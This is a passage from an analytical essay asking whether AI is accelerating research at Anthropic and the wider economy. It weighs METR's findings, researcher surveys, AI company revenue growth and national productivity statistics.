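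Whether this looks like a level jump or a rate jump depends on which models are included. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support a single step up at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the unreleased models makes the line look steeper and a rate jump more plausible, but the public can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

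The best public score on the Epoch index rose by about 19 points between the middle of METR's earlier period and the middle of its later one. Under the assumption about effective computing power, that is a nearly 19-fold increase. If Anthropic's models improved by a similar amount while their growth rate rose 1.9-fold, a rough calculation gives a scale exponent of about 0.2, or between 0.1 and 0.4 across METR's range. A positive exponent would mean hyperbolic growth if it lasted. But a single step in the growth rate would produce the same figure, and two averages are not enough to distinguish a step from hyperbolic growth. The figure also doesn't show whether research has passed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, since Anthropic was also adding chips.

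Anthropic's researchers still use AI mostly as an assistant, not a replacement. But The Indian Express reports that METR found AI's contribution to the speed-up had grown over time, and that it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. If it does, a single rise in the growth rate could become a continuing acceleration.

METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident of this, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation, according to Infobae. Forecasts had also been unreliable. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

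Researchers' own estimates of the speed-up are much higher than METR's and much less reliable. Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing. Tasks that AI does not speed up also limit the overall gain. A commenter on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa points out that if half of a job is not coding and has to keep pace with the rest, even instant coding can at most double the output.

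### From faster coding to a faster economy

The same limit may apply outside the AI companies. In the discussion of Kwa's post, a participant describes testing more product ideas at lower cost but finding good ones about as often as before. In that case, the break would look large if measured by code written, but small or absent if measured by successful products.

Companies report uneven productivity gains from AI. In a November 2026 survey by the National Association for Business Economics, described in NPR's *Democrats win House by largest margin in 50 years* (2026), one firm in five reported measurable, widespread gains. About half reported some gains that were not widespread, and around 30% either did not use AI or thought it was too soon to judge. These answers suggest the effects have grown since the earlier survey in which nine in ten executives reported none, though the two surveys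 asked different people different questions.

Revenue shows a clearer acceleration. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration could come from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so combined growth would speed up even if neither company's own growth did, just as one fast-growing sector can speed up the growth of a whole economy.

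The mix of companies probably doesn't explain all of the faster growth. If OpenAI's revenue grows 3.5-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and their combined revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025, the total should grow about sixfold in 2026. Eightfold growth would require at least one of them to speed up, but a few good months could also produce that figure. Each company's revenue can therefore show a jump in the growth rate of demand for AI, but not whether the technology improved at a new rate, because sales also depend on prices, marketing and how quickly customers adopt it.

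National productivity statistics are the slowest of these measures to show a break. Suppose productivity growth normally varies by about one percentage point from year to year. If AI permanently raised average growth by half a point, the rise would take about 16 years to reach twice its statistical error. A three-point rise would stand out within a year or two. Ordinary world growth is therefore strong evidence that an economic explosion is not already under way, but almost no evidence against a recent change of slope in AI itself.
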